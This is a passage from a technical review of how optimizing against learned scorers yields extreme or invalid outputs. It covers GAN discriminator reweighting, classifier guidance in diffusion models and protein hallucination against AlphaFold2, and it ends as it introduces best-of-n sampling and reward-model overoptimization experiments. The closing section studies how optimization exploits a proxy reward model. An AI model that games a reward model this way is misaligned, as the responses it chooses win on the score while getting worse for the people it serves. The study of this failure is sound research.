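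Azadi and colleagues compared weighted acceptance with a fixed cut-off on data with 25 clusters. Weighted acceptance raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70% to 90% and lost no clusters. The fixed cut-off, using a discriminator they had not trained further after finishing the GAN, gave the best samples, but from only 4 of the 25 clusters. On ImageNet, weighting raised the Inception Score from 62.36 to 76.08 and improved FID by about one point. The exact weighting rule would have rejected nearly every sample, so they raised the acceptance rates, which made the weights approximate.

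Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, use the same weights to guide a random walk through the generator's input numbers. With an optimal discriminator, p_generator(x) × exp(d(x)) equals p_data(x), so sampling in proportion to this product gives typical images. Maximizing d(x) alone instead gives images that the generator underproduces. The walk raised the Inception Score of an existing CIFAR-10 generator from 8.22 to 9.09. Like any method that selects among a generator's outputs, the walk cannot recover a cluster that the generator never produces.

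Both methods depend on a good discriminator. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN's discriminators classified over 98% of training photographs correctly, but only 50–55% of new ones, no better than guessing. The discriminators had memorized the training set, so a discriminator that is useful for training a generator may be poor at recognizing realistic images in general. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) used a discriminator to reject samples from a text generator, but this did not improve the trade-off between quality and diversity.

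### A fixed target compared with one that keeps learning

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) gives the clearest comparison between training against a frozen network and training against a retrained one. It builds on a method that trains an image generator to minimize FID-like distances directly, using features from a frozen encoder. These distances score a whole set of images at once, so unlike a frozen discriminator, they don't reward the generator for making the same image every time. But the generator can still exploit whatever the features fail to measure.

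In one run, the distance measured with Inception, the training target, fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the distance measured with CLIP, which was not used in training, rose by 8.5%. Gao and colleagues also searched for a single noise pattern to add to every image from a finished generator. The best pattern was plainly visible, yet it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

Their remedy keeps three frozen encoders and adds one that continues to learn. In alternating steps, this encoder changes to increase the measured difference between real and generated images, and the generator changes to reduce it. The encoder could increase the measured difference without detecting anything new by multiplying all its features by a constant, since doubling them quadruples the measurement. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that real images always have the same spread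 in every direction. Without the rescaling, FID rose to 10.69.

The table compares versions of one small generator. The last column averages the distances measured by three encoders that were not used to train the generator, scaled so that real validation photographs score 1.

| Version | FID | Distance on unused encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3.71 | 15.06 |
| Three frozen encoders | 1.00 | 8.45 |
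| Three frozen encoders, trained for longer | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| Additional encoder, frozen | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| Additional encoder, retrained | 0.79 | 6.03 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The frozen and retrained versions of the extra encoder start from the same network, and both take as long to train as the longer run with three frozen encoders. Only the retrained version helped, so neither extra features nor extra computation explains the gain. When measured with the unused encoders, images from the run with the retrained encoder are still six times as far from the training photographs as real validation photographs are, even though their FID is lower than that of the real photographs. An FID that low is therefore a sign of over-optimization, which retraining reduced but did not eliminate.

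The benefit also varied in size. The distance on unused encoders fell from 5.46 to 3.20 for a larger generator of the same type, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for the largest model of another type. The paper shows cleaner-looking pictures but reports no human ratings. A discriminator that keeps learning can still miss errors if it looks at too little of the image. When Gao and colleagues added an ordinary GAN discriminator that classifies small patches and also learned throughout training, the distance on unused encoders rose slightly, from 8.45 to 8.90.

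## Classifier guidance in diffusion models

GAN training keeps correcting the classifier while the generator learns. Classifier guidance instead uses a trained classifier to steer a trained diffusion model as it generates an image, without changing either model. The diffusion model provides a strong prior. Whether the image is typical, extreme or invalid depends largely on the guidance strength.

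### Diffusion sampling with a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes training images with random Gaussian noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise, often adding back a smaller amount of fresh noise, until a clean image remains. The network's estimate also gives the gradient of log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of training images mixed with the amount of noise at step t. This gradient, called the score function, points in the direction that makes the noisy image x more probable fastest.

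Guidance toward a category A adds a multiple of the classifier's gradient at every step:

∇ log p_t(x) + (1 + w) × ∇ log p_t(A | x)

The number w is the guidance strength. The classifier has to judge half-finished images, so engineers usually train it on noisy photographs. The aim is to draw samples from a distribution proportional to

p(x) × p(A | x)^(1+w)

At w = −1, the classifier has no influence. At w = 0, by Bayes' rule, the distribution is p(x | A), the ordinary distribution of members. Higher values favour members the classifier is more confident about, and in the limit only those with the highest confidence remain. In theory, increasing w moves the output gradually from typical to extreme examples, while p(x) prevents outputs that look like static.

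### Fidelity at the cost of diversity

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* to trade diversity for fidelity. They reached an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. They also matched BigGAN-deep with as few as 25 passes through the network per image, while covering more of the variety in real images.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) reports separate measures of fidelity and diversity for the 128 × 128 model. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones. Guidance raised precision from 0.70 to 0.78 and lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.59. FID, which depends on both, improved from 5.91 to 2.97.

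That improvement doesn't continue as w grows. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that FID is best at low guidance strengths, while the Inception Score keeps rising as guidance gets stronger, and very strong guidance saturates the colours. BigGAN's truncation trick gave a similar pattern.

Researchers often check guidance by running the guiding classifier on the finished images, but an exploit would pass that test. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports the classifier's accuracy on these images together with an FID computed only against real images of the target class, because stronger guidance raises accuracy but lowers quality and diversity.

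### Guidance without a separate classifier

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans got the same trade-off from diffusion models alone. They trained one network to denoise images both with and without being given the category, and combined its two estimates:

(1 + w) × ∇ log p_t(x | A) − w × ∇ log p_t(x)

By Bayes' rule this equals the earlier expression, provided that all the estimates are exact.

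Ho and Salimans removed the classifier partly because they were suspicious of the metrics. According to Kawar and colleagues, they suggested that repeatedly following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID and the Inception Score. Since exploits often transfer between classifiers, guidance might improve both scores without improving the pictures.

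Classifier-free guidance also produces images of very high fidelity, so such an attack can't be necessary for the gain, though it may have contributed in classifier guidance. Samples still drift toward extreme examples without a separate classifier. The difference between the two denoising estimates is itself the gradient of log p_t(A | x), so the method still follows an implicit classifier.

### Why guidance overshoots the intended distribution

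*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) shows that guided sampling doesn't draw from the intended distribution, p(x) × p(A | x)^(1+w), even if every gradient is exact. To sample from it correctly, we would need to form that distribution from clean images first and then add noise to it. Guidance instead adds noise first and then applies the classifier at each noise level, which gives a different result.

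The two bell curves from the start of the report, centred on 1 for A and −1 for B, show the size of the difference. Let s run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished sample. Under the standard noise-free version of the sampler, the guided path works out to

dx/ds = 1 + 2w × p_s(B | x)

where p_s(B | x) is the probability, at that noise level, that x came from B. Without guidance, every sample moves right by exactly 1, which turns N(0,1) into N(1,1). Guidance adds a further push whenever x might still belong to B. At the start, when x is only noise, that probability is ½ for every sample, so even samples that were heading for the middle of A get pushed outward.

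Solving this equation for the median sample gives the third column below.

| w | Median of the intended distribution | Median of guided samples | Real members of A further out than the guided median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.28 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.81 | 3.72 | 0.3% |

The gap keeps widening as w grows. Chidambaram and colleagues prove for the same pair of curves that when w is large enough, nearly all guided samples land beyond √w. The peak of the intended distribution moves out only about as fast as half the logarithm of w.

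### From typical to extreme to invalid

With bell curves, a sample further out gets higher confidence. Chidambaram and colleagues also studied a case where it doesn't. Their two categories are uniform distributions over squares with sides of length 1, centred at 2 and −2 on the horizontal axis. The squares don't overlap, so a perfect classifier gives every point in the right-hand square a confidence of exactly 1. Raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1, so the intended distribution for the right-hand square stays uniform however much w increases.

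At w = 0, guided samples fill the square evenly, but as w increases they crowd toward its right edge, the part of the category farthest from the other category. For the one-dimensional version, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the probability of a sample ending near the far edge approaches 1 as w grows.

This happens because the classifier's score is constant only on fully denoised points. Noise blurs the two squares into each other, so halfway through sampling the confidence still rises from left to right. With a large w, the push carries samples beyond the far edge of their category before the classifier's confidence levels off and the push fades. The denoising gradient then pulls them back to that far edge, the first part of the category they reach, and too little noise remains for them to spread out again.

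Samples can also become invalid on this route through empty space, because training includes almost no noisy examples there and the model's estimates may be poor. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any level of error in the learned gradients, however small, there are categories and estimates within that level for which a large enough w puts nearly every sample outside the data. The proof doesn't show that every imperfect model fails this way. In the experiment with squares, they estimated the gradients by random sampling, which leaves small errors, and some samples ended outside the square at high w. The best setting was w = 3, which concentrated the samples most sharply while keeping far more of them inside than higher strengths did.

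Increasing w alone moves the samples from typical at w = 0 to valid but extreme at w = 3, and beyond that a growing share is invalid. The classifier is correct throughout, so the invalid samples come from exploiting the generator's errors.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose using the largest guidance strength w at which the average path doesn't swing out and turn back. On handwritten digits with classifier-free guidance, this rule again gave w = 3, and they also thought those samples looked best.

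The rule failed on ImageNet, where paths toward the tiger category didn't turn back even at the highest strength tested. The paper therefore measured how far pixel values strayed outside the valid range of 0 to 255, which it calls support error. The best-looking tigers came from the largest setting with no support error. This was w = 4, which the paper reports as 5 because its scale uses the whole multiplier, 1 + w. Peacocks also looked good at that setting, but killer whales and porcupines already had some support error, and basketballs looked poor at every strength.

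This is only a rough test of validity. Static with legal pixel values would pass it, and the experiment used only 50 images per category. Still, the results show that images break down at different guidance strengths in different categories, so no single strength is safe for all of them.

### Magnified features and one favoured sample

Pfrommer and colleagues begin from an observation about classifier-free guidance. The model that isn't given the category usually makes much worse images than the one that is. They therefore represent the first, the unconditional model, by a single bell curve. They represent the category by several, which might stand for flowers of different colours, all equally far from the centre of the unconditional curve. With these assumptions they could solve for the guided distribution exactly:

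p_guided(x) = W(x) × Σ πₖ N(x; c + (1 + w)(μₖ − c), (1 + w)Σ₀)

Here c is the centre of the unconditional curve, μₖ and πₖ are the centre and share of cluster k, and Σ₀ is the covariance shared by all the curves. The sum magnifies the category because it multiplies each cluster's distance from c by 1 + w. The weight W(x) counteracts this. It is largest at the sample the guided model would produce from starting noise of exactly zero, and it approaches zero far from that sample.

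With two clusters centred on −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and w = 2, the sum places the clusters at −9 and 9. The weight trims their outer sides, which leaves the median of the right-hand cluster at 8.1. Hardly any real member of that cluster lies beyond 6, so guidance can take samples well outside the category in this model too.

However, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the loss of variety is limited. W never becomes narrower than one of the original clusters, however large w is, so the output shifts toward the zero-noise sample without collapsing onto it. They call that sample "prototypical", but in the two-cluster case it lies at 0, between the clusters, where real members are rare.

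In both accounts, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a category. Their results differ because they assume different unconditional models and category shapes. Chidambaram and colleagues use an unconditional model that represents both categories perfectly, so the extra push fades once a sample clearly belongs to A. Pfrommer and colleagues use one too crude to represent the clusters, so its predictions keep differing from the conditional model's, and the push continues even inside the category. The squares also have hard edges where returning samples pile up, which bell curves lack.

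The crude unconditional model seems the more realistic assumption for today's image generators, and Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on large ones, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B. Stronger guidance moved images along the directions that separate their clusters from the unconditional average, but had no net effect along random directions. The team also chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. As guidance increased, the version shown by the zero-noise sample became more common, but some variety remained even at w = 11.

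The account doesn't match real models exactly. Starting a real model from zero noise often gave damaged images, so the paper removed only the coarse part of the noise, which sets the layout. The paper also calls the shared covariance unrealistic, since images from an unconditional model should vary more than images of one category. I trust the account more for the direction of these effects than for their size.

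### Classifiers that guide better

So far, the classifier has been perfect or implicit. A real classifier has errors, and guidance uses its gradient, which ordinary training doesn't directly constrain.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) show in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* that a classifier can predict probabilities accurately and still have inaccurate gradients. They multiply the correct probability by 1 + δ sin(nx₁), where x₁ is one coordinate of the input. This adds a ripple of height δ whose slope is proportional to δ × n. If δ = 1/n, the ripple's height shrinks as n grows, but its slope stays the same. In their simulation, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the KL divergence between the correct and predicted probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the divergence fell tenfold while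 the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

The same paper gives conditions under which this can't happen. The classifier must be smooth, meaning that the slope and curvature of its log-probability stay within certain limits, and the correct classifier must meet the same limits. Then a KL divergence of ε² between the two implies a gradient error of at most order d × ε, where d is the number of input dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the noise level. No better rate in ε is possible under these conditions, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold guarantees only about a tenfold reduction in the error of the gradient used for guidance.

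Sahu and colleagues note that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions, but smoothness helped in practice. They trained two digit classifiers that differed only in their activation functions. One used smooth functions, and the other used functions with sharp corners. The classifiers were almost equally accurate (86.7% and 86.1%). When each was used to guide a diffusion model, a separate classifier trained on clean digits recognized more of the images guided by the smooth classifier.

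*GradCheck* (2024) compared guidance from a classifier that was robust to noisy images with guidance from one that wasn't. For most of the process, the non-robust classifier's gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions from one step to the next. The images it guided scored over 80 percentage points lower on accuracy and 100 points worse on FID. Accuracy was the share of images that the guiding classifier itself assigned to the target class, so most of these images weren't even successful exploits. The inconsistent gradients probably cancelled out over many steps, or the denoising removed their effects.

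Dhariwal and Nichol had trained their classifier on noisy images. Kawar and colleagues added adversarial training to the same design. They attacked noisy photographs and stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier. Without early stopping, heavy noise combined with a full attack could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

With the robust classifier, precision rose further, from 0.78 to 0.82, and FID improved slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85. Recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Kawar and colleagues used the guidance strength that worked best for each classifier, which was twice as high for the robust one, so part of the change may come from moving further along the same trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

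They also asked people to judge the images, since an attack on Inception wouldn't fool a person. Evaluators compared 200 pairs of images, each pair sharing a category and starting noise, and chose the image that was more realistic and better matched the category. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest reported no difference. This preference is real but modest, and far smaller than the difference between the two kinds of classifier in searches over raw pixels. We would expect a smaller difference here because the diffusion model already prevents most of the static, and training on noisy images had probably made the ordinary classifier's gradients more meaningful.

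### When samples stay in the category

Even a perfect classifier can't keep samples valid if the rest of the sampler is inaccurate. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy, 2026) proves that accuracy is enough when each category occupies a separate, convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). If all the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough, guided samples then converge to the target category's region from any starting noise and for any w of 0 or more.

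They picture each category as exerting a force on the sample. The target category pulls the sample in and the others push it away, and near the end of sampling the pull is always stronger. The result holds in any number of dimensions, whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. It does not determine where in the region a sample ends up, so it is consistent with the crowding at the edge of the square.

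The convexity condition is unlikely to hold for photographs, since a blend of two lion photographs is usually not a photograph of a lion. Cao and colleagues have no proof for non-convex cases, but their samples still converged when they tried two-dimensional shapes that weren't convex.

They conclude that invalid samples come from errors in the learned gradients or from overly coarse steps. Their proof may require smaller steps as the guidance strength w grows, so a schedule that works at low strength can fail at high strength. Chidambaram and colleagues used only 25 steps for their ImageNet images, which may have contributed to the out-of-range pixels.

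Errors in the gradients are harder to control. Training makes the gradient estimates accurate on average for noisy versions of real images, but strong guidance moves samples to regions where such images are rare. A model can therefore have a low training error and still be inaccurate along the path that guidance takes. Cao and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main obstacle to extending their result to learned models.

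## Proteins designed by maximizing a structure predictor's confidence

Researchers can test a designed protein by making the molecule and seeing whether it folds, whereas judging a generated image requires people or another classifier. Since 2021, several groups have searched for proteins whose shape a neural network predicts with high confidence. About a fifth of the proteins from one search passed laboratory tests. A similar search using a more accurate network produced almost nothing usable until a second network redesigned the proteins.

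### Sequences, folds and structure predictors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence is the order in which the 20 kinds appear. Most natural chains fold into a definite three-dimensional shape, called a fold. Folds consist largely of coils called alpha helices and flat sheets of beta strands, connected by loops. Amino acids that avoid water mostly end up on the inside. A random sequence almost never folds into a definite shape.

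A structure predictor estimates a protein's shape from its sequence and gives a confidence score for that estimate. Researchers train predictors on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive of structures determined in laboratories. Here the category is "sequences that fold into a stable shape" and the score is the predictor's confidence. This score is an indirect measure of the category, because the network learned to predict shapes from proteins that have one. Its training data contained little information about what makes a chain clump together or keeps bacteria from producing it.

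### Hallucination with trRosetta

*De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues, 2021) started from random sequences of 100 amino acids. It used the structure predictor trRosetta, which gives a probability distribution for the distance between each pair of amino acids and for their relative orientation. These distributions are broad for a random sequence. The search replaced one randomly chosen amino acid at a time to make them narrower, without aiming at any particular shape. The name "hallucination" comes from programs that alter a picture until a network detects faces in it.

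The search maximized

F = D_KL(P ‖ Q) − D_KL(f ‖ f_PDB)

P is trRosetta's prediction, and Q is the prediction of a background network that isn't given the chain's amino acid sequence. The first term is the KL divergence between them, averaged over all pairs of residues. It is zero if the sequence adds no information to the prediction. If Q were spread evenly over the 37 possible distance ranges and P put all its probability in one of them, the divergence for that pair would be ln 37, or about 3.6. The second term penalizes sequences that use the 20 amino acids in proportions f that differ from those in the PDB.

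Each search tried 40,000 mutations. The program always accepted a mutation that raised F. If a mutation lowered F, the program accepted it with probability exp(ΔF/T), where ΔF is the change in F and T is a "temperature" that started at 0.1 and halved every 5,000 attempted mutations. A mutation that lowered F by 0.1 therefore had a 37% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 0.03% chance after 15,000 attempts.

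Anishchenko and colleagues treat the two terms as rough substitutes for P(structure | sequence) and P(sequence), the same division into classifier and prior as in activation maximization. The prior is very weak because it doesn't change when a sequence is shuffled, so it can't penalize placing hydrophobic amino acids on the protein's surface.

The researchers generated 2,000 proteins, picked high-scoring ones of varied shape, and removed by hand those with internal holes, large water-repelling surface patches or badly formed helices and sheets. They produced the remaining 129 in bacteria. Of these, 27 formed single chains or small clusters and had the expected mix of helix and sheet, judging by how they absorbed polarized light. That measurement can't confirm the exact fold, so the three structures the researchers determined experimentally are better evidence. After alignment, corresponding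 atoms in the model and the real protein were typically 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms apart for the three proteins (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The third protein was a version whose surface the researchers had edited. Its two halves each matched the model well but were slightly misplaced relative to each other.

The sequences were unrelated to natural ones, so the network was not reproducing memorized proteins. The shapes were also unlike most natural proteins of that length, with longer helices and strands and fewer loops. Anishchenko and colleagues noted that they closely resembled the "idealized" proteins that human designers had built from physical principles, and concluded that trRosetta had learned the essential features of protein structure from irregular natural examples. The search may also have contributed to the resemblance, because a regular helix is easy to predict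 and so gives sharp distributions. In the terms used here, the proteins that folded are valid but extreme. Most of the 27 were also unusually resistant to heat, with 21 staying folded above 70 °C.

### AlphaFold2 sequences before and after redesign

Anishchenko and colleagues expected that a more accurate predictor would make hallucination more precise. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used hallucination with AlphaFold2 to design single chains and rings of two to seven identical chains. Their score combined AlphaFold2's estimates of its accuracy, for each amino acid and for the overall shape, with a measure of the ring's symmetry.

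The searches usually converged within a few hundred steps, and Wicky and colleagues tested 150 of the confident designs in the laboratory. Virtually none dissolved in useful amounts. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the expected size and the expected mix of helix and sheet. Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, and compared them to the images that fool classifiers.

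They then kept the predicted shapes, discarded the original sequences, and used a network called ProteinMPNN to generate new sequences. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the network, which receives only the positions of the protein's backbone atoms. It chooses the amino acids one by one in random order, based on the backbone's shape and the amino acids already chosen. Given the backbone of a natural protein, it picks the same amino acid as the natural sequence at each position 52.4% of the time.

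Wicky and colleagues generated 24 to 48 new sequences per shape, and used AlphaFold2 only to check that they were still predicted to fold as intended. Bacteria produced large amounts of 71 of the 96 proteins tested, though Dauparas and colleagues count 73 in their report of the same experiment. Fifty had the expected size, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallize 19 of the designs and solved seven structures, which differed from the design models by a median of only 0.6 ångströms. The search against AlphaFold2 had therefore found valid shapes, even though the sequences it produced for them were unusable.

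Bayes' rule helps to explain why redesigning the sequences with ProteinMPNN helped. Hallucination searches for a sequence that makes P(structure | sequence) as sharp as possible, however odd that sequence is. ProteinMPNN samples from an estimate of P(sequence | structure), which favours the sequences that real proteins of that shape tend to have. Redesign therefore supplies the prior on sequences that the search lacked. It also replaces hundreds of rounds of optimization with a choice among a few dozen finished candidates, which Wicky and colleagues thought made overfitting much less likely.

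### Why trRosetta's sequences did better

The two experiments differed in several ways besides the predictor.

| | Anishchenko and colleagues | Wicky and colleagues, before redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | trRosetta | AlphaFold2 |
| Score | Contrast with a background prediction | Predictor's estimate of its own accuracy, plus symmetry |
| Sequence term in the score | Amino acid proportions | None |
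| Length of search | 40,000 attempted mutations | A few hundred steps |
| Choice of designs to test | By score, then by hand | By confidence |
| Proteins | Single chains | Single chains and rings |
| Expected size and helix–sheet mix | 27 of 129 | 0 of 150 |

The rings were a harder task, but that can't be the main reason for the failure, because ProteinMPNN's sequences worked for the same kinds of shape. Search length doesn't explain the difference either, since the trRosetta search was far longer. Search length may still matter for a given predictor.

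Tests with other predictors give better evidence that the failed sequences exploited errors specific to AlphaFold2. Wicky and colleagues ran the sequences through RoseTTAFold2, which did not confidently predict the structures of most of them but did for almost all of the ProteinMPNN sequences. Jendrusch, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDesign*, found a similar result with a third predictor, ESMFold, whose predictions moved closer to the intended shape for 92.2% of single-chain designs after a different network redesigned their sequences.

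The trRosetta designs had done fairly well on a comparable check. Anishchenko and colleagues simulated the folding of all 129 with Rosetta, a program that is based on physical energies and was not used in the search. For 82 of them, the lowest-energy shape Rosetta found when starting from a stretched-out chain was close to the predicted one. Only 27 passed in the laboratory, so a design can pass a second model's check and still fail when it is made.

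Greasy surfaces are another possible cause. AlphaDesign's unredesigned sequences used too many large greasy amino acids, and trRosetta's sequences had the same problem to a lesser degree. Many of the trRosetta proteins stuck together in pairs or small groups, perhaps because the PDB contains many proteins that do this naturally. When Anishchenko and colleagues replaced greasy surface amino acids in some of them, those proteins separated into single chains.

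One could instead add solubility to the score, as Kosugi and Ohue did for short chains in *Solubility-Aware Protein Binding Peptide Design Using AlphaFold* (2022). The improvement they reported was calculated from solubility indices for the amino acids, and the new term in the score was built from such indices too. A search can improve a value calculated this way without producing anything that dissolves.

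*Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues* (Goverde, Pacesa and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that greasy surfaces are not the only problem. Its AlphaFold2 search produced sequences with few greasy amino acids on the surface, yet none of the proteins dissolved.

There is good evidence that AlphaFold2's sequences were exploits, but it is unknown why trRosetta's were less often exploits. The reason could be the predictor itself, the penalty on amino acid proportions or the inspection by hand, and none of these studies tested which. Swapping the predictors while keeping everything else the same would help to settle this.

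### What redesign depends on

When a second network chooses the sequence, its training data also determines which sequences are typical. Goverde and colleagues wanted water-soluble versions of shapes that occur only in cell membranes, where a protein's surface has to be greasy. ProteinMPNN's training data included membrane proteins with similar shapes, so it put back the greasy amino acids typical of membrane proteins rather than soluble ones. Biasing it toward water-loving amino acids helped only slightly. After the researchers retrained it on soluble proteins alone, 10 of 13 designs for one membrane shape dissolved, as did 13 of 15 for another.

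Redesign can also fail when the shape itself is hard to make. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, Pretorius, Nikov and colleagues (2025) evolved long, spiral proteins built from repeated units. They used a score that combined AlphaFold2's confidence with a classifier for this type of protein, and they rewrote the sequences with ProteinMPNN. Five of the six designs made of helices worked, but none of the six that mixed helices and strands or the 12 made mostly of strands did. Later, adding caps to the ends produced two strand-based proteins that behaved as expected.

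AlphaFold2's confidence did not differ significantly between the five successes and the 19 failures. This is a limited test because every design had already passed a confidence threshold, which left little room for a difference. All five successes were also helical, so any measure that separated the groups might only have been detecting helices.

The designs also lacked some natural variety. Natural strand-based spirals are split roughly 70 to 30 between the two directions of twist, but every designed one was right-handed. Pretorius and colleagues noticed that AlphaFold2 often predicted right-handed spirals, with low confidence, for the poor sequences at the start of a search. Reversing the twist later would require changing the whole structure at once, so the early bias probably persisted.

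### BindCraft

Researchers had found AlphaFold2 useful for filtering designs before they succeeded in optimizing against it. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that the success rate for binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, rose between eightfold and 30-fold when researchers used AlphaFold2 to discard doubtful designs from an energy-based method. In *Behind the Paper*, the developers of the program BindCraft recall wondering why they shouldn't design proteins directly with AlphaFold2 if it was so good at identifying successful designs. The failures of 2022 are one reason not to, but BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, has several defences against them.

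BindCraft starts with a random binder sequence and predicts how the binder and target fit together using AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold trained on protein complexes. It then uses the gradient of the network's confidence to change the sequence so that the confidence rises. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft uses all five trained copies of the network by default, to avoid the biases of any one. SolubleMPNN, a relative of ProteinMPNN, then redesigns the binder except where it touches the target. Finally, BindCraft filters the designs with PyRosetta, which uses Rosetta's energies, and with the single-protein version of AlphaFold. The single-protein version isn't used in the search, but it is closely related to AlphaFold-Multimer, so it may share some of its errors. PyRosetta is a more independent check.

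In the first laboratory test, seven of nine designs bound their target, a human immune protein called PD-L1. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports the developers' success rates as 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The part of the binder that touches the target comes directly from the search, so direct optimization against AlphaFold2 can give valid results. Using five networks may help, and having to fit a real protein may also help.

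BindCraft's success is less certain outside the task it was built for. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used the unmodified program to design much shorter chains. It detected no binding for those designed for PD-L1 and its partner PD-1, though some designed for two other human proteins bound strongly.

The filters can also pass proteins that are unlikely to fold correctly. In *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026) randomly replaced amino acids in natural proteins. More than a handful of such changes usually ruins the fold. When AlphaFold2 was also given related natural sequences, it still confidently predicted the original shape for over 60% of the proteins with 30% of their amino acids replaced, apparently by inferring the shape from those sequences. Without them, almost no protein passed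 once 20% of its amino acids had been replaced.

Designers usually run the filter without related sequences, but even then it passes more mutated proteins if ProteinMPNN redesigned them first. With 10% of the amino acids replaced, about 10% of the natural proteins passed, compared with nearly 60% of the redesigned ones. Some of the redesigned proteins might tolerate the replacements, since such proteins tend to be very stable, but Korbeld and colleagues did not make them in the laboratory to check. However, ESMFold's pass rates were nearly the same for both sets, which suggests that much of the increase comes from AlphaFold2's higher confidence in ProteinMPNN's sequences.

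## Best-of-n sampling scored by a stand-in for human judgement

A reward model stands in for people, much as the structure predictor in protein design stands in for a laboratory, because people are too slow and expensive to consult about every response a language model writes. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a search then looks for responses that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-n sampling, the search only picks the highest-scoring of n responses that the generator wrote unaided. This is a mild form of optimization, but with enough samples it can still make the chosen responses worse.

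### Learning a score from comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a real dataset. Someone asked two language models who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. A reward model learns from thousands of such choices. Engineers usually build one by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and adding a layer that outputs a single number, r. They then assume that

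probability that a person prefers response a to response b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. A lead of 1 therefore means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward model therefore has no natural zero that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. If every candidate is bad, one of them still gets the highest score.

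### The KL cost of best-of-n

The usual formula for how far best-of-n moves the output from the generator's ordinary distribution is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula for the KL divergence, let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u for these responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

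With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 3.17 nats for n = 64 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. For large n, each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that the generator practically never writes the same response twice and that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general an upper bound. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact for long, free-form answers and moderate n. It can be far off for short answers. If a generator has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw.

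Best-of-n also can't multiply any response's probability by more than n. If the generator writes a certain string of gibberish once in a billion samples, best-of-n with n = 1,000 selects that string at most once in a million runs. This limit acts as a strong prior, which a search that edits the text directly lacks.

### Gold-model experiments

Finding out when best-of-n starts to do harm takes a great many human judgements, because someone has to judge the winners at many values of n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and compared pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model as the independent judge.

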